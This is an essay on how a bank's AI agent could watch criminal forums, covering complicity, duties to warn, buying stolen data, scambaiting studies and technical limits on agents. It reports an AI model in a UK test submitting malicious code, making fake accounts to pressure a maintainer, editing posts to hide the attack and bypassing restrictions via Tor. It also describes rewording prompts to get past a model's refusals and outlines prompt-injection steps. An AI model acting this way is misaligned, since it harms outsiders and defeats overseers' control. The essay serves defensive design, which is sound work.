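Collectors are more likely to help a crime through ordinary conversation than by knowingly repairing a thief's software. Members trust a persona partly because it gives them something, and the Department warns that this may mean useful information, services or tools. Each answer can look harmless by itself. An agent might explain an error message, then suggest a better software library, then recommend sending requests more slowly so that the site doesn't notice. The last answer is advice on avoiding detection, but the agent may mistake it for another programming tip.

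A persona also lends credibility to the people it talks to. A stranger who asks a seller sensible questions makes the offer look genuine, and the replies make the thread look busy. In the wider trial of DarkBot by Bossi and colleagues, BlackHatWorld threads that DarkBot joined had a median of 18 messages from other members, compared with 7 in other relevant threads from the same period. On Dread the medians were 9 and 6. The team presents this as an association, because the threads differed in topic and DarkBot may have joined livelier ones. But if DarkBot caused even part of the difference, an agent that joins a thread selling stolen records is helping to publicize the sale.

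Eliciting answers in public can do more direct harm. Bossi and colleagues hope that agents can move knowledge "from private channels into public spaces", where defenders can analyse it, but criminals can read it too. During the controlled test, any member could read the extra tools and techniques that came up in DarkBot's threads. A criminal needs the working details to copy a technique, while a defender often needs to know only that it exists. The technical details that DarkBot drew out about the CAPTCHA method, for example, may have been more useful to other members than to Google.

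Asking in private avoids this problem but intrudes more on the member's privacy. When the member is selling stolen records, the safety of possible victims should come before the member's privacy, which is another reason for the bank to have written to the seller privately.

Publication can also help criminals. Thomas and colleagues cite Moore and Clayton's research on taking down criminal websites, which discusses the danger of telling criminals about flaws in their systems. If a threat report explains how investigators recognised a gang, the gang can change its habits. Bossi and colleagues will share DarkBot's code only with researchers they approve, but they released links to the public threads from their evaluation. The links let others check the results but also lead readers straight to the answers. A bank doesn't have to prove its results to reviewers, so it can give the details to whoever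 can fix the problem and keep them out of anything it publishes.

### Whether it would have spread anyway

Supporters of public questioning can reply that members would have shared the details eventually. Reagle distinguishes between essential and potentially essential contributions to a wrong. A contribution is essential if the wrong could not easily have happened without it, and potentially essential if the wrong would have depended on it had events gone differently. Someone who smuggles a rifle to an assassin makes an essential contribution, while a back-up assassin who never has to shoot makes a potentially essential one. An agent that draws out a method members would have explained a month later contributes less than one that draws out a secret, but it still contributes.

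An agent that asks about a criminal method in public contributes to the crime partly by spreading the method sooner. Suppose a method of emptying bank accounts would have reached the forum in two weeks anyway, and members who know it rob ten people a week in total. If the agent's question gets someone to post it today and nobody can block it, about 20 more people lose money. If the answer allows banks to block the method within three days, only about four more do, and the method no longer works by the time it would have spread anyway. A public question is therefore easiest to defend when somebody can act on the answer quickly.

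Usually nobody can know what would have happened without the question, but DarkBot's controlled test gives some evidence. The threads without DarkBot produced 69% as many tools, techniques and similar items as those with it, so members volunteer a lot without being asked. But they did not volunteer the same things, and nothing comparable to the CAPTCHA disclosure appeared in the matching thread on the other forum. The reply that members would have shared the information anyway is therefore fairly good for general talk about tools, but weak for the specific details that make an agent's questions worth asking.

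### When silence is wrong

A bank that reads about a planned fraud and does nothing has probably not aided it under American law. Kagan writes that failing to act rarely counts as aiding and abetting unless the person had an independent duty to act. Her opinion cites an earlier case in which social media companies knew that ISIS supporters were using their platforms but "stood back and watched". The Court held that this was not enough to count as aiding and abetting.

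Lepora and Goodin reach a similar conclusion in *On complicity and compromise*. According to their summary of the book, some cases of wilfully overlooking a wrong fall short of complicity because they contribute nothing to it. Silence becomes complicity if criminals know that nobody will report them and this encourages them to offend again. A secret observer can hardly encourage criminals in this way, because they don't know the observer is there.

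Donohue (2024), in *Silence as complicity and action as silence*, thinks accounts of this kind miss something important. For example, a board member who knows that the company is doing serious wrong and says nothing seems complicit, even if speaking up would have changed nothing and he did not want the wrongdoing to continue. Donohue argues that people have duties concerning how others deliberate, and that someone who stays silent when they ought to speak is complicit because they have failed in such a duty. Donohue classes Lepora and Goodin's theory as based on intention, which does not fit their causal definition, but the example is a problem for a causal theory too.

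Lepora and Goodin could answer that the board member's silence was potentially causal, since an objection might have worked. A better answer is that silence can be seriously wrong without being complicity. For example, a lifeguard who ignores a struggling swimmer does something terrible but isn't anyone's accomplice. Donohue's theory also doesn't settle when people must speak, which a collector needs to know. The bank's duty to warn its customers has a simpler basis: they trusted it with their money and data, it knows about the danger, and warning them takes little effort.

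Some legal duties follow the same reasoning. American law does not generally require people to rescue strangers, but in *Tarasoff* (1976) California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens somebody must take reasonable care to protect that person. Under the GDPR, a bank in the EU must report a breach of personal data to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the bank must also inform the people affected without undue delay. The bank's first sample matched on the first night, so by the fourth night its 72 hours are nearly over.

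Other duties depend on the crime. Thomas and colleagues note that failing to report terrorist activity may be an offence in Britain, even for someone who discovers it during research. For computer crime, the Department of Justice advises collectors to report ongoing or impending offences promptly to the FBI or the Secret Service, but presents this as good practice. DarkBot's team promised to report imminent harm through responsible disclosure, which normally means privately telling whoever can fix a problem and giving them time, often weeks, to do so. That is too slow to stop a fraud planned for the next day.

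An agent triggers the duty to warn more often because it reads more. An analyst who opens fifty posts a day may see a credible threat once a month, while an agent may see several in a night, most of them against people with no connection to the bank. But under data protection law, the bank is supposed to discard whatever it doesn't need for its search. The bank can reconcile the two by having the agent keep details about strangers only if they face serious and imminent harm, and only until someone has passed on the warning.

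### Child-abuse material

A collector that comes across images of child abuse has to stop immediately. American law makes it a crime to knowingly receive or possess such images, or to access them intentionally. Thomas and colleagues add that possession is an offence in Britain and Germany, generally with no exemption for research, and they advise care when copying sites automatically. The collector therefore cannot save an image as evidence or open more pages to confirm what it has found.

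An agent that opens such a page by accident has not knowingly sought it, but once its log records what was there, the bank would struggle to call the next visit an accident. There may also be more copies than the bank realises, because browsers store images from pages they have opened. An agent that reads pages through screenshots makes another copy and sends it to the model provider. To avoid obtaining pornographic images or malware, DarkBot never downloaded attachments.

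As soon as a page appears to contain child abuse, the agent should end the session, record only the address and the time, and alert a named person. That person should report the address, without opening it, to the police or a specialist hotline, such as the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain or the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. They should also get legal advice at once about any copies left on the bank's machines, because both keeping and deleting them can cause legal trouble. The agent will sometimes stop for an innocent page, but a wrong report takes up little of a hotline's time, and a second look by the agent could be a crime.

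### The list for tomorrow morning

At two o'clock on the fourth night, the bank's agent opens a member's post recruiting callers. It lists 60 people with their phone and account numbers. From nine in the morning, the callers are to ring them, claim to be from their bank's fraud department and persuade them to move their savings to a "safe" account. Because the list is in the post itself, the agent has read it before any filter could be applied. The matching program identifies 23 of the 60 as the bank's customers.

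The analyst normally reads the agent's report at eight, which would leave only an hour, so the agent should wake someone instead of waiting. That person should take two minutes to check that the post exists and contains what the agent reported, then protect the 23 customers. The bank can delay large transfers from their accounts to new recipients and send a warning through its app. Phoning is a bad way to warn them, because a call from the real bank would sound just like the fraud.

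The bank has no relationship with the other 37 people, but it knows about the danger and they don't. Their account numbers show where they have accounts, so the bank can send each of their banks the details of its own customers and give the police the full list. It should ask for nothing in return. The Department of Justice warns that people who contact the owners of stolen data can appear to be extorting them, for example if they offer help only in exchange for a purchase.

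Warning the people on the list may expose the bank's account on the forum. If they are all ready for the call, the recruiter will suspect that someone is reading the thread and may look closely at new accounts. The bank can make the connection less obvious by sending the same warning to all its customers, which would also protect anyone else in the stolen file. If it still loses the account, it can register another, whereas an exposed human informant might be attacked. The bank was watching the forum to prevent fraud, so keeping the account is a poor reason to let a fraud happen.

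The police may already be watching the recruiter, and the Department recommends early contact with them partly so that collectors don't disrupt an investigation. The bank should therefore call the police straight away, but it should not wait for permission before delaying transfers. For university researchers, intervening can also distort what they are measuring, a problem Moore and Clayton weighed in their own work. Distorted data is a real loss, but the researchers should accept it because so many people's savings are at risk.

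The agent may also be wrong. Bossi and colleagues tested the component of DarkBot that names attack techniques on 105 threat reports that experts had already labelled. Only 19% of the 2,479 labels it produced were correct. The test shows that a model can produce many false findings that look like finished analysis. It does not measure how often an agent would misread a threat, and choosing among more than 200 techniques is harder than recognising a list of names. The recruiter could also have invented the plan to see which banks react.

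The certainty the bank needs depends on how it will use the finding. If a needless warning costs a customer €20 in time and worry, and a timely one saves €2,000 on average, warning is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above 1%. An accusation needs much better evidence. Thomas and colleagues cite the 2016 killings of suspected drug users and dealers in the Philippines as a reason to be careful with data that could identify suspects. The bank should give the police the post, the alias and the time, explain that an AI agent found them, and leave out any guess about who the recruiter is.

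By ten in the morning, the recruiter is complaining in the thread that the people on the list seem to have been warned. In reply, the seller offers the full set of 40,000 records at a reduced price.

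## Buying from criminal markets

The seller is asking $300 for a file of 40,000 records, less than a cent each. The bank knows that the records belong to real customers and that the thief got in with a contractor's login, but it has no list of the people affected. Buying the file looks like the cheapest way to get one.

Many researchers, including Kühn and colleagues and DarkBot's team, will read criminal sites or even talk to people there, but refuse to pay.

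### The case against paying

Paying for stolen data rewards the theft and may fund the next one. The seller also learns that this kind of data sells. On a forum where strangers judge each other by past deals, a completed sale makes the next buyer more willing to trust the seller. Reading a thread has none of these effects, and asking a question has them only to a small degree.

A bank that buys back its stolen data may also encourage more theft. A fraudster will pay no more for a record than he expects to make from it, but a bank may pay much more to protect its customers and its reputation. If thieves learn that victims will buy, they can steal data just to sell it back, which is close to demanding a ransom.

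A single $300 purchase is probably too small to have these effects, as defenders of buying can argue. But if a thousand banks each ran an agent that bought one such file a month, they would pay criminals $3.6 million a year, several times the sales that prosecutors attribute to the OLVX market since 2023. Agents make buying on this scale more likely, because they can find offers and haggle over them all night at almost no cost.

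These arguments are all about consequences, so a purchase could still be justified if it damages a criminal trade more than the money helps it. Buying information that the buyer could get another way is much harder to justify.

### What American law asks about a purchase

According to the US Department of Justice, federal prosecutors have not typically charged anyone merely for trying to buy back their own stolen data. The remaining legal risk to a buyer depends on who owns the data, what kind of data it is and who is selling it.

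A bank that buys its own customers' records runs little risk of prosecution, and so does a security firm that buys them with the bank's permission. But a stolen file may also contain other victims' data. A buyer who had no reason to expect this is unlikely to face charges. On discovering the extra records, the buyer should promptly set them apart, stop reading or using them, and then give them to the police, tell their owner, or do both.

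In the free sample, 17 of the 200 rows matched no customer. At the same rate, the full file would hold about 3,400 such records. Some may be misspelt names, but others may belong to strangers, so the bank could not claim to be surprised if it bought strangers' data. The Department warns that knowingly buying other people's data without their permission carries some legal risk and raises questions about the buyer's motives.

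Most US federal statutes on stolen passwords and account numbers apply only to someone who intends a further crime, such as fraud. The German offence of handling stolen data also requires an intention to profit or to harm someone. American trade secret law is riskier for a buyer. Buying a trade secret by accident is not a crime, but buying one known to be stolen can be if the buyer means it to benefit someone other than its owner and knows that this will hurt the owner. The owner can also sue. If the file turned out to include a competitor's method for scoring loans, the bank should not look at it.

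The seller's identity matters most, and the buyer usually cannot discover it. Paying a group that the United States has designated as a foreign terrorist organisation is a crime if the buyer knows about the group's connection to terrorism, even if the buyer does not want to support it. Sanctions go further because the US Treasury can impose a civil penalty on a buyer who did not know that the seller was on a sanctions list, although a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation.

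The Department tells companies to make every effort to check whom they are paying, and points them to the Treasury's searchable list. It also accepts that they probably can't learn the real identity of someone selling stolen data. Searching the list for a forum alias proves very little, so a careful company may reduce its penalty but can't rule one out. Sanctions change often, so a buyer has to check the rules in force on the day of payment instead of relying on the guidance. EU sanctions regulations have usually excused people who neither knew nor had reason to suspect that they were paying a listed person. But a bank that sent cryptocurrency to an anonymous thief might struggle to show that it had no reason for suspicion.

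Buying malware or details of a security flaw to defend against them is also generally legal. The exceptions are purchases from a prohibited seller and purchases of programs designed mainly to intercept communications secretly, which may be illegal even to possess. Some forums make newcomers buy or supply malware or stolen data to prove that they are criminals. The Department warns that complying could put a practitioner in legal jeopardy. Such a purchase is also harder to justify than buying back one's own records, because it recovers nothing for any victim.

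Even when a purchase is legal, the seller may take the money and send nothing, keep selling copies to others, or send a file containing malware. Sellers also know that a company they cheat will be reluctant to report it.

### What academic researchers have bought

Researchers have sometimes bought from criminals because only a paying customer could see what they wanted to study. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and Enright, 2011) describes more than 100 purchases of medicines, replica goods and software advertised in spam. The purchases were made to find out which banks processed the card payments, since a bank's name appears only when a payment goes through. A handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of these products, so defenders could put pressure on those banks instead of chasing tens of thousands of websites.

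The team attempted 120 orders, each with a different prepaid card, and 56 went through. They bought only non-prescription medicines and software they already had a licence for. They used none of the products and planned to destroy almost all of them. No sales network received more than $277. The university's ethics board did not review the purchases because the study had no human subjects, so the researchers decided for themselves, with advice from lawyers. They judged that the knowledge was worth far more than the small amount of support they gave the merchants.

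In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues studied merchants who sell fake Twitter accounts to spammers. Over ten months, they bought 121,027 accounts from 27 merchants at a median price of four cents each. Krebs on Security (2013) reports that they spent more than $5,000 in total, while SC Magazine's *Twitter accounts created to spread spam malware are easy to create* reports just under $5,000. The researchers estimate that the merchants earned between $127,000 and $459,000 from such sales. Their own spending was therefore equivalent to between 1% and 4% of the merchants' estimated earnings, which is small but not negligible.

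Twitter had agreed to the purchases beforehand. The researchers bought no accounts on other services because they could not get permission from those companies. They used the purchased accounts to learn how merchants got past Twitter's checks, and Twitter then disabled 95% of the accounts that these merchants had registered. Immediately afterwards, 90% of newly bought accounts were suspended on arrival. Two weeks later the figure had fallen to 50%, so the merchants had partly recovered.

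The purchases did not take the accounts off the market either. The team left the passwords unchanged so that Twitter could see whether the merchants would sell the same accounts twice. The merchants resold about 6% of them, roughly 7,000 accounts, to other buyers. They could have sold those buyers different accounts, so the extra harm was probably slight. But they easily sold the same digital goods again, and the seller of the bank's file could do so just as easily.

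For the 2019 study *Hack for Hire*, Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues posed as customers and asked 27 services to hack the Gmail accounts of 34 victims they had invented. They filled the accounts with altered business emails and gave the victims websites and, in many cases, invented colleagues or spouses. Google helped them monitor the accounts during the hacking attempts.

Only five services attacked anyone. Ten never replied, nine refused the job, and three were frauds. One of the frauds took a prepayment, then asked for and received more money to get past the second login step, but never tried to log in. The successful break-ins cost between $100 and $460 each, and one service raised its price from $123 to $383 during negotiations.

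Asking a stranger to hack someone would normally be solicitation, but in this study the researchers controlled every target and Google had agreed, so no real person lost anything. The attackers also left traces that helped Google find other accounts they had targeted. The main remaining objection is that the researchers paid criminals to hack.

In all three studies, the researchers got their information from the transaction itself, and in two of them the company whose service was abused had agreed. None of the researchers bought stolen records of real people. The studies are therefore much better precedents for buying herbal pills or empty accounts than for buying 40,000 customers' bank details.

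### Agents that pretend to be victims

Scambaiting can yield some of the same information as a purchase, but without paying the fraudster. If the fraudster reveals a bank account or wallet, a payment company can block it or the police can trace it.

*ScamChatBot* (Acharya, Sautter et al., 2024) used this method on fraudsters who offer to recover locked accounts for a fee. Over 101 days, the system posted about 19,000 messages on X, posing as people who had lost access to an account or a wallet. More than 11,700 suspected scam accounts replied, and a chatbot built on ChatGPT talked with 450 scammers by email, X and Instagram. When a scammer asked for money, the chatbot said the payment had failed and asked for another way to pay, repeating this until the scammer had no other methods to offer.

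X confirmed abuse in more than 80% of the accounts the team reported, and used them to find and act against over 3 million linked accounts. The team read 45 of the conversations and found no innocent person among them. With a sample that size, up to about 6% of the 450, or nearly 30 people, could still have been innocent (at 95% confidence). That risk seems tolerable when the chatbot can at worst waste somebody's time. Reporting people to a payment company is more serious, and PayPal linked only 41% of the PayPal accounts it found to known kinds of fraud or risk.

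*Anansi* (Pitumpe and Rahmati, 2026) applied a similar method to fake job offers. In these scams, a "recruiter" promises easy money for tasks such as rating products, but the victim has to deposit cryptocurrency to withdraw the supposed earnings. Anansi posed as a job seeker and contacted 7,028 phone numbers, nearly all from public scam reports. It got replies from 1,901 and collected 354 different wallet addresses, which had taken in about $12.3 million. It stopped writing to a scammer once it had an address. It also found 135 scam websites, fewer than a third of which were already on VirusTotal, a service that combines many security companies' warnings.

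Anansi contacted its targets first, whereas ScamChatBot waited for them to reply to a post, so Anansi was more likely to contact the wrong people. Of the numbers on Anansi's list, 692 were landlines, which suggests that some scammers had faked their numbers or that members of the public had mistyped them. About 3,000 others received a message and never answered. Most of these had probably been abandoned, but some may belong to people who had nothing to do with a scam.

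### LURE and the people it called cybercriminals

A third system chose its targets on weaker grounds. *The Imitation Game* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes LURE, which posed as a customer of people who sell sexual video chats on Telegram. Some of these sellers are fraudsters who record their customers and blackmail them. LURE searched 98 groups and channels, used a language model to pick out advertisements, and wrote to all 120 accounts it identified as likely providers. It first asked about prices, then steered the conversation towards payment.

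The team counted 53 of the 120 as active, although 15 of these never answered LURE's message. Thirty gave payment details, which Yao and colleagues report as a success rate of 56.6% (30 of 53). The rate is 79% among the 38 who answered and 25% among all 120 LURE contacted.

None of these figures shows how many of the 30 were fraudsters. A blackmailer will quote a price and send a payment code, but so will a sex worker who intends to provide the service. The team bought nothing, so they could not find out which sellers would have delivered. They had better evidence about one seller, who sent LURE to an app that promoted gambling and rewarded users for recruiting others. Yao and colleagues describe paid video sex chat as a legal grey area in many countries, yet for most of the paper they call the people they contacted cybercriminals.

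The study had more human supervision than the other two. An ethics board approved it, and a law professor advised the team throughout. Researchers read every message before it went out, ended conversations when a seller seemed uncomfortable, and deleted the data afterwards. This is good practice. It protects sellers from rude or explicit messages, but not from being treated as criminals.

Some of the assurances are also hard to accept. LURE recorded Telegram user IDs and 62 payment disclosures, many for Alipay or WeChat, where accounts normally lead to a real person. Yet the team apparently decided it did not have to inform the sellers, on the grounds that it collected no personally identifiable information. LURE also sent sellers' messages and pictures to GPT-4 through OpenAI's servers, although the team reports sharing nothing with third parties.

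The model sometimes refused to take part. LURE replaced words such as "nude chat" with "chat" in the model's input, and after a refusal it retried up to three times with milder wording. Yao and colleagues treat these refusals as technical errors. Some probably were, but a refusal might also have been a reason to ask whether the seller was a suitable target.

### Whether a feigned purchase is taking part

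An agent that never pays avoids the main objection to buying, because the criminal gets no money. Pretending to agree to a deal is not conspiracy either, as long as the agreement stays a pretence. But the pretence can still affect what the criminal does next, so it matters whether the agent poses as a victim or a buyer.

If a fraudster targets an invented person, the fraud cannot succeed, and he has less time to defraud real people. But a data thief who expects a buyer may steal more, which harms real people. Feigned purchases are therefore easier to justify when the goods can only hurt the researchers themselves, as with the invented targets in *Hack for Hire*.

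An agent that pretends to cooperate with a fraudster can also end up taking part in the fraud. Some of the fake employers that Anansi talked to asked for likes on YouTube videos or visits to app store pages. An agent that actually did this to keep the conversation going would be manipulating a public site for a fraudster, even if it sent no money.

Deception mostly wastes the scammers' time and angers them. Half of the scammers who talked to ScamChatBot stayed in contact for at least 57 minutes, though they didn't spend all of that time typing. Of the 450 scammers, 207 expressed resentment before the end, and some threatened the invented victim. Their accounts could also be reported and closed. Scammers have little reason to object to these harms if they were trying to rob the person they were talking to.

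Pitumpe and Rahmati argue that the risk to scammers is minimal because their agent behaves as a real target would, and their ethics board waived consent partly on that basis. The argument is reasonable for people who run scams but weaker for those who send the messages under duress. Some scam workers are trafficking victims, held in guarded compounds and punished when they miss their targets. Unproductive conversations are already an ordinary part of their day, so one agent changes little, but a thousand agents might make every day unproductive and expose them to more punishment.

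As far as their papers show, none of the three teams later told the people it had deceived that they had been part of a study. Acharya and colleagues explain that doing so might have warned other scammers or provoked revenge. That is a good reason not to tell an extortionist, but it hardly applies to a sex worker on Telegram, who might want to know why they lost working time to a customer who was never going to pay.

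This harm would grow if LURE's developers achieved their larger aim of flooding such networks with bots until the trade becomes unprofitable. Wasting a blackmailer's time may spare a victim, but doing the same to a sex worker only takes away income. A campaign on that scale would need a way to distinguish blackmailers from sex workers other than their willingness to accept payment, which both groups share.

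### Who gains from the $300

The bank wants to buy the file to learn which customers were affected, but its security team can get a better list from the bank's own access log, which shows that the contractor's login opened 52,000 customer records. The bank has to treat all 52,000 people as affected, because the thief may have copied every record and offered only some for sale. Buying the file would not let the bank remove anyone from that list.

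| Choice | Seller | Bank | Customers in the file | Future victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | Gains $300 and a completed sale | Probably gets the file, and takes on the legal risk | Gain almost nothing, since the seller keeps a copy | Worse off, because theft has paid |
| Refuse | Gains nothing from the bank | Loses nothing that its log cannot supply | Depend on the bank's own protection | Slightly better off |
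| Refer to the police | May be identified | Gives up some control over timing | Keep the bank's protection and may see the sale stopped | Better off if the police act |

The seller would probably deliver, since the sample was genuine and the Twitter merchants filled 140 of the 144 orders that researchers placed. But eight of those merchants also tried to sell the researchers the same accounts again as new, so the delivered file might be incomplete. Even an honest seller could not guarantee that nobody else had a copy.

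Buying would be easier to defend if the bank had no log and could not work out whose records the thief had accessed. The file might then be the only way to find the people at greatest risk, and $300 is very little compared with their savings. The bank should still go to the police first, because they may already have the file or be able to get it without rewarding the seller.

If the bank refuses to buy, it avoids rewarding the seller, but a fraudster may still pay the $300 tomorrow, so the bank has to rely on the extra checks to protect the 52,000 accounts. Referring the case to the police has the best chance of helping people beyond the bank, although the police may not have time to investigate a $300 offer. The bank should send them the thread, the alias and the price, and protect its customers as if nobody will follow up.

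Like ScamChatBot and Anansi, the bank could pretend to accept the offer and ask where to send the money. It could then give the wallet address to the police. The usual danger of posing as a buyer is smaller here, because the thief has lost the contractor's login and cannot easily steal more from this bank. However, the address may not help the police. One scammer told Anansi's operators that each address was valid for only 30 minutes. The seller might also become suspicious when no money arrived, just as the police were starting to take an interest. The police are in a better position than the bank to decide whether a real or pretended purchase would help, and to make it under legal supervision.

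The analyst reports the offer that afternoon, and the officer who takes the call asks the bank to keep watching but not to contact the seller again. The analyst then adds a sentence to the agent's instructions: "Do not buy anything or write to anyone."

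## Limits built into the agent

The analyst's instruction, "Do not buy anything or write to anyone", may not be enough. It is text in the same context as the model's goal and the forum's pages, and the model has to apply it afresh at every step. Even with the message function switched off, the agent can still post replies through the browser. If the bank wants to rule out an action, it should block that action in the software, so that the agent cannot take it even if the model misreads the instruction or reasons its way around it.

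### What an agent did in a British test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, an agent strayed from the task and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. Anthropic, which developed the model, gives the same figure in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

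In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project that accepts contributions from the public. It created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged the submission, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A human reviewer caught the code, so it was never approved, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic regards the behaviour as severe.

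Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. UK AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The bank's agent works under milder conditions, since it is reading a forum rather than attempting a hacking challenge. However, it too has a goal it may not be able to reach by permitted steps, and there is a stranger who could help it.

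A clear prohibition helps, but not reliably. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, and the team rewrote the summary from just before the malicious submission. When they made 16 additions to it indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section reading "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25. Operators would normally put such an order in the agent's main instructions, where it might work better, but the bank would not accept a 12% chance of its agent writing to the seller.

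Asking the agent what it would do is also a poor test. Starting from the same rewritten summary, the team either let Mythos 5 resume the task or asked it about the attack. Once the summary held about four of the additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person, but when it resumed the task, it kept attacking. Its reasons for calling the maintainer fictional were often circular. In some answers, it argued that a responsible exercise would never make it attack a stranger, so the stranger had to be part of the exercise. The bank's agent could likewise conclude that if it can use a reply box, the bank must have meant it to.

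More than one model has this problem. In 100 further simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer, and two of them never did. It is hard to predict behavior in real use from these figures, because GPT-6 Astra usually reasoned that its tools were fake, and Anthropic's newer models, which rarely attacked, suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment.

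The most useful finding for an operator is that when Mythos 5 gave up, its reasoning mainly mentioned practical obstacles, such as a blocked email connection and a CAPTCHA that kept it from opening an account. The prospect of harming somebody often did not stop it.

### A gateway between the agent and the forum

The bank can build such barriers into a gateway, a small program that fetches pages for the agent under fixed rules. The gateway does not interpret language, so the model cannot argue for an exception to those rules. The gateway has to be the agent's only route to the network, because Mythos 5 used Tor to bypass some of the restrictions it encountered. It should also run on a machine whose files the agent cannot change.

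To keep observation passive, the gateway makes browsing read-only. Browsers usually submit forms with a different kind of request from the one they use to fetch pages, and the gateway blocks that kind except for the forum's search box. An employee logs in beforehand and the gateway holds the session cookie, so the agent never has a password. Some sites also let visitors act by clicking an ordinary link, for example to accept an invitation, so the gateway should fetch only known types of page, such as boards, threads and search results. With these limits, the agent cannot reply, register or push the seller's thread up the board, but it also cannot see anything the forum hides until a visitor replies.

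The forum's administrator can read the agent's search terms, so the gateway should block any search that contains the bank's name. The agent then has to find mentions of the bank by reading new threads, which is slower.

A list of permitted sites restricts the agent to sites that someone has already reviewed. It prevents the agent from accessing an unrelated company's server or using a stolen login there. A considerable drawback is that the agent can no longer follow a site that moves. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to propose new addresses and for a person to add them the next morning. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a similar approach. After its incident, the institute paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring.

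The duty not to pay criminals is the easiest to enforce, because an agent without money cannot buy anything. Any program can create an empty cryptocurrency wallet, so the bank has to withhold funds, cards and the keys to existing wallets. The agent then cannot make test purchases or join forums that charge for entry. It can still promise to pay unless its browsing is read-only.

A ban on downloads protects people whose data is in stolen files and keeps malware off the bank's machines. The agent passes links to the matching program instead. The gateway strips images from pages in case they show child abuse, which also removes the screenshots that sellers post as proof. Stolen records can also appear in the text of a post, as the list of 60 people did on the fourth night. The gateway can recognize account numbers by their fixed format, send them to the matching program and replace them with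 placeholders before the model sees the page, but it would miss most names because they have no such format.

The gateway should also block the agent from reading its private messages. A private message is the easiest way for a suspicious seller to send text to this particular agent. The analyst who wrote to the seller can read the replies instead, though this slows the bank down somewhat if a seller writes at midnight.

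Rate limits reduce the load on the forum and on the volunteers who carry Tor traffic. They also prevent the search from turning into mass collection. At 60 pages an hour, the agent can read 600 in a ten-hour night, which is plenty for one seller's thread, but copying a market of 300,000 pages would take 500 nights. To restrict profiling, the gateway can block access to the profiles and posting histories of everyone except the seller, though the bank then cannot check whether an interested buyer is a known fraudster.

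Finally, the agent needs a stop condition that a program can apply, such as ending the session and phoning the analyst after five refused requests. UK AISI's alarm went off on 28 July because data was leaving through Tor, three days after the unsanctioned actions began. The bank's agent uses Tor all night, so the bank can't rely on unusual Tor traffic as a warning, but a run of refused requests is a clear sign that the agent is trying something it shouldn't. Harmless mistakes will sometimes trigger the stop, and the bank will lose a night's watching. A hostile member could also trigger it deliberately, but the bank would at least know that something was wrong.

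The bank should test all these limits from inside the agent's environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during an outside partner's tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Before each session, a script could try to post a reply, open an unlisted site and download a file, and start the agent only if every attempt fails.

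### Prompt injection on a forum

These limits matter most when someone on the forum is trying to take control of the agent. In general terms, a prompt injection works like this:

1. Someone places text for AI readers where an agent is likely to look, such as a post, a signature or a part of the page that people cannot see. The writer doesn't need to know whose agent will come.
2. The agent opens the page because it is relevant to the goal, and the model receives the planted text with the rest.
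3. The model mistakes the text for part of its task, perhaps because it resembles a rule of the site or a note from the operator.
4. The model chooses the action that the text suggests, such as sending a message or opening a link.
5. A tool carries out the action, and the writer gets information or some other benefit.
6. If the agent has saved the instruction in its memory, it may repeat the action in the next session.

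Something similar happened by accident in the UK test. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate, with directions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used the notes. Text on a public page changed what the later agents did, even though nobody was attacking them.

Filters are meant to stop an injection at the second or third step, by recognising the text before the model acts on it. The gateway works at the fifth step, so its protection doesn't depend on how the text is worded. Read-only browsing alone leaves a gap at that step, because a web address can carry information. If the agent requests a page whose address ends with the bank's name, the site's owner learns the name. The gateway can narrow this gap by fetching only addresses that already appear on a page from the forum, though the agent's choice of link may still reveal something.

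Limiting the agent's permissions does not protect the report it writes. Planted text could make the agent write that the seller has withdrawn the offer, and the analyst would stop watching a live sale. Planted text can't change the count of matching records, because the count comes from the matching program and never passes through the model. The analyst has to read the thread before the bank changes its plans based on anything else in the report.

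The gateway also makes a successful injection less rewarding, because a seller who takes over a read-only agent can do little more than waste its time or mislead the analyst.

### Topic checks, filters and refusal

A program cannot check some duties by matching fixed patterns. The gateway can recognise an account number or an unlisted address, but it cannot distinguish a conversation about fraud from one about somebody's illness. The bank needs a model to do that, and the model will sometimes be wrong.

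A topic check decides whether the agent should read or join a discussion. It protects members who are not talking about crime, and it can keep the agent away from subjects the bank has no reason to investigate. DarkBot's check ended the process without saving anything if a thread was off limits. Threat intelligence resembles the material that safety filters are meant to block. Bossi and colleagues decided against an existing filter, Llama Guard 3, because it classified most hacking-related content as unsafe. Their own check rejected far less, but still 8.5% of the hacking texts, mostly because they contained too little to ask about. Such a post can still be important to a bank, since a seller may write only "bank data, 40k, ask for sample". The bank's check should therefore exclude a few forbidden subjects and let everything else through. If it runs on the bank's own machine, the excluded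 text never reaches the model provider.

Filters on outgoing text check what an agent writes before anyone receives it. They can stop an agent like DarkBot from asking a harmful question or making a remark that reveals the operator. The bank's agent writes only to the analyst, so its filter should remove details about strangers that the report doesn't need. If the filter removes too much, the analyst cannot warn the other banks whose customers appear on a fraudster's list. The gateway can therefore keep the original page in a locked file that a person can open when there is a reason.

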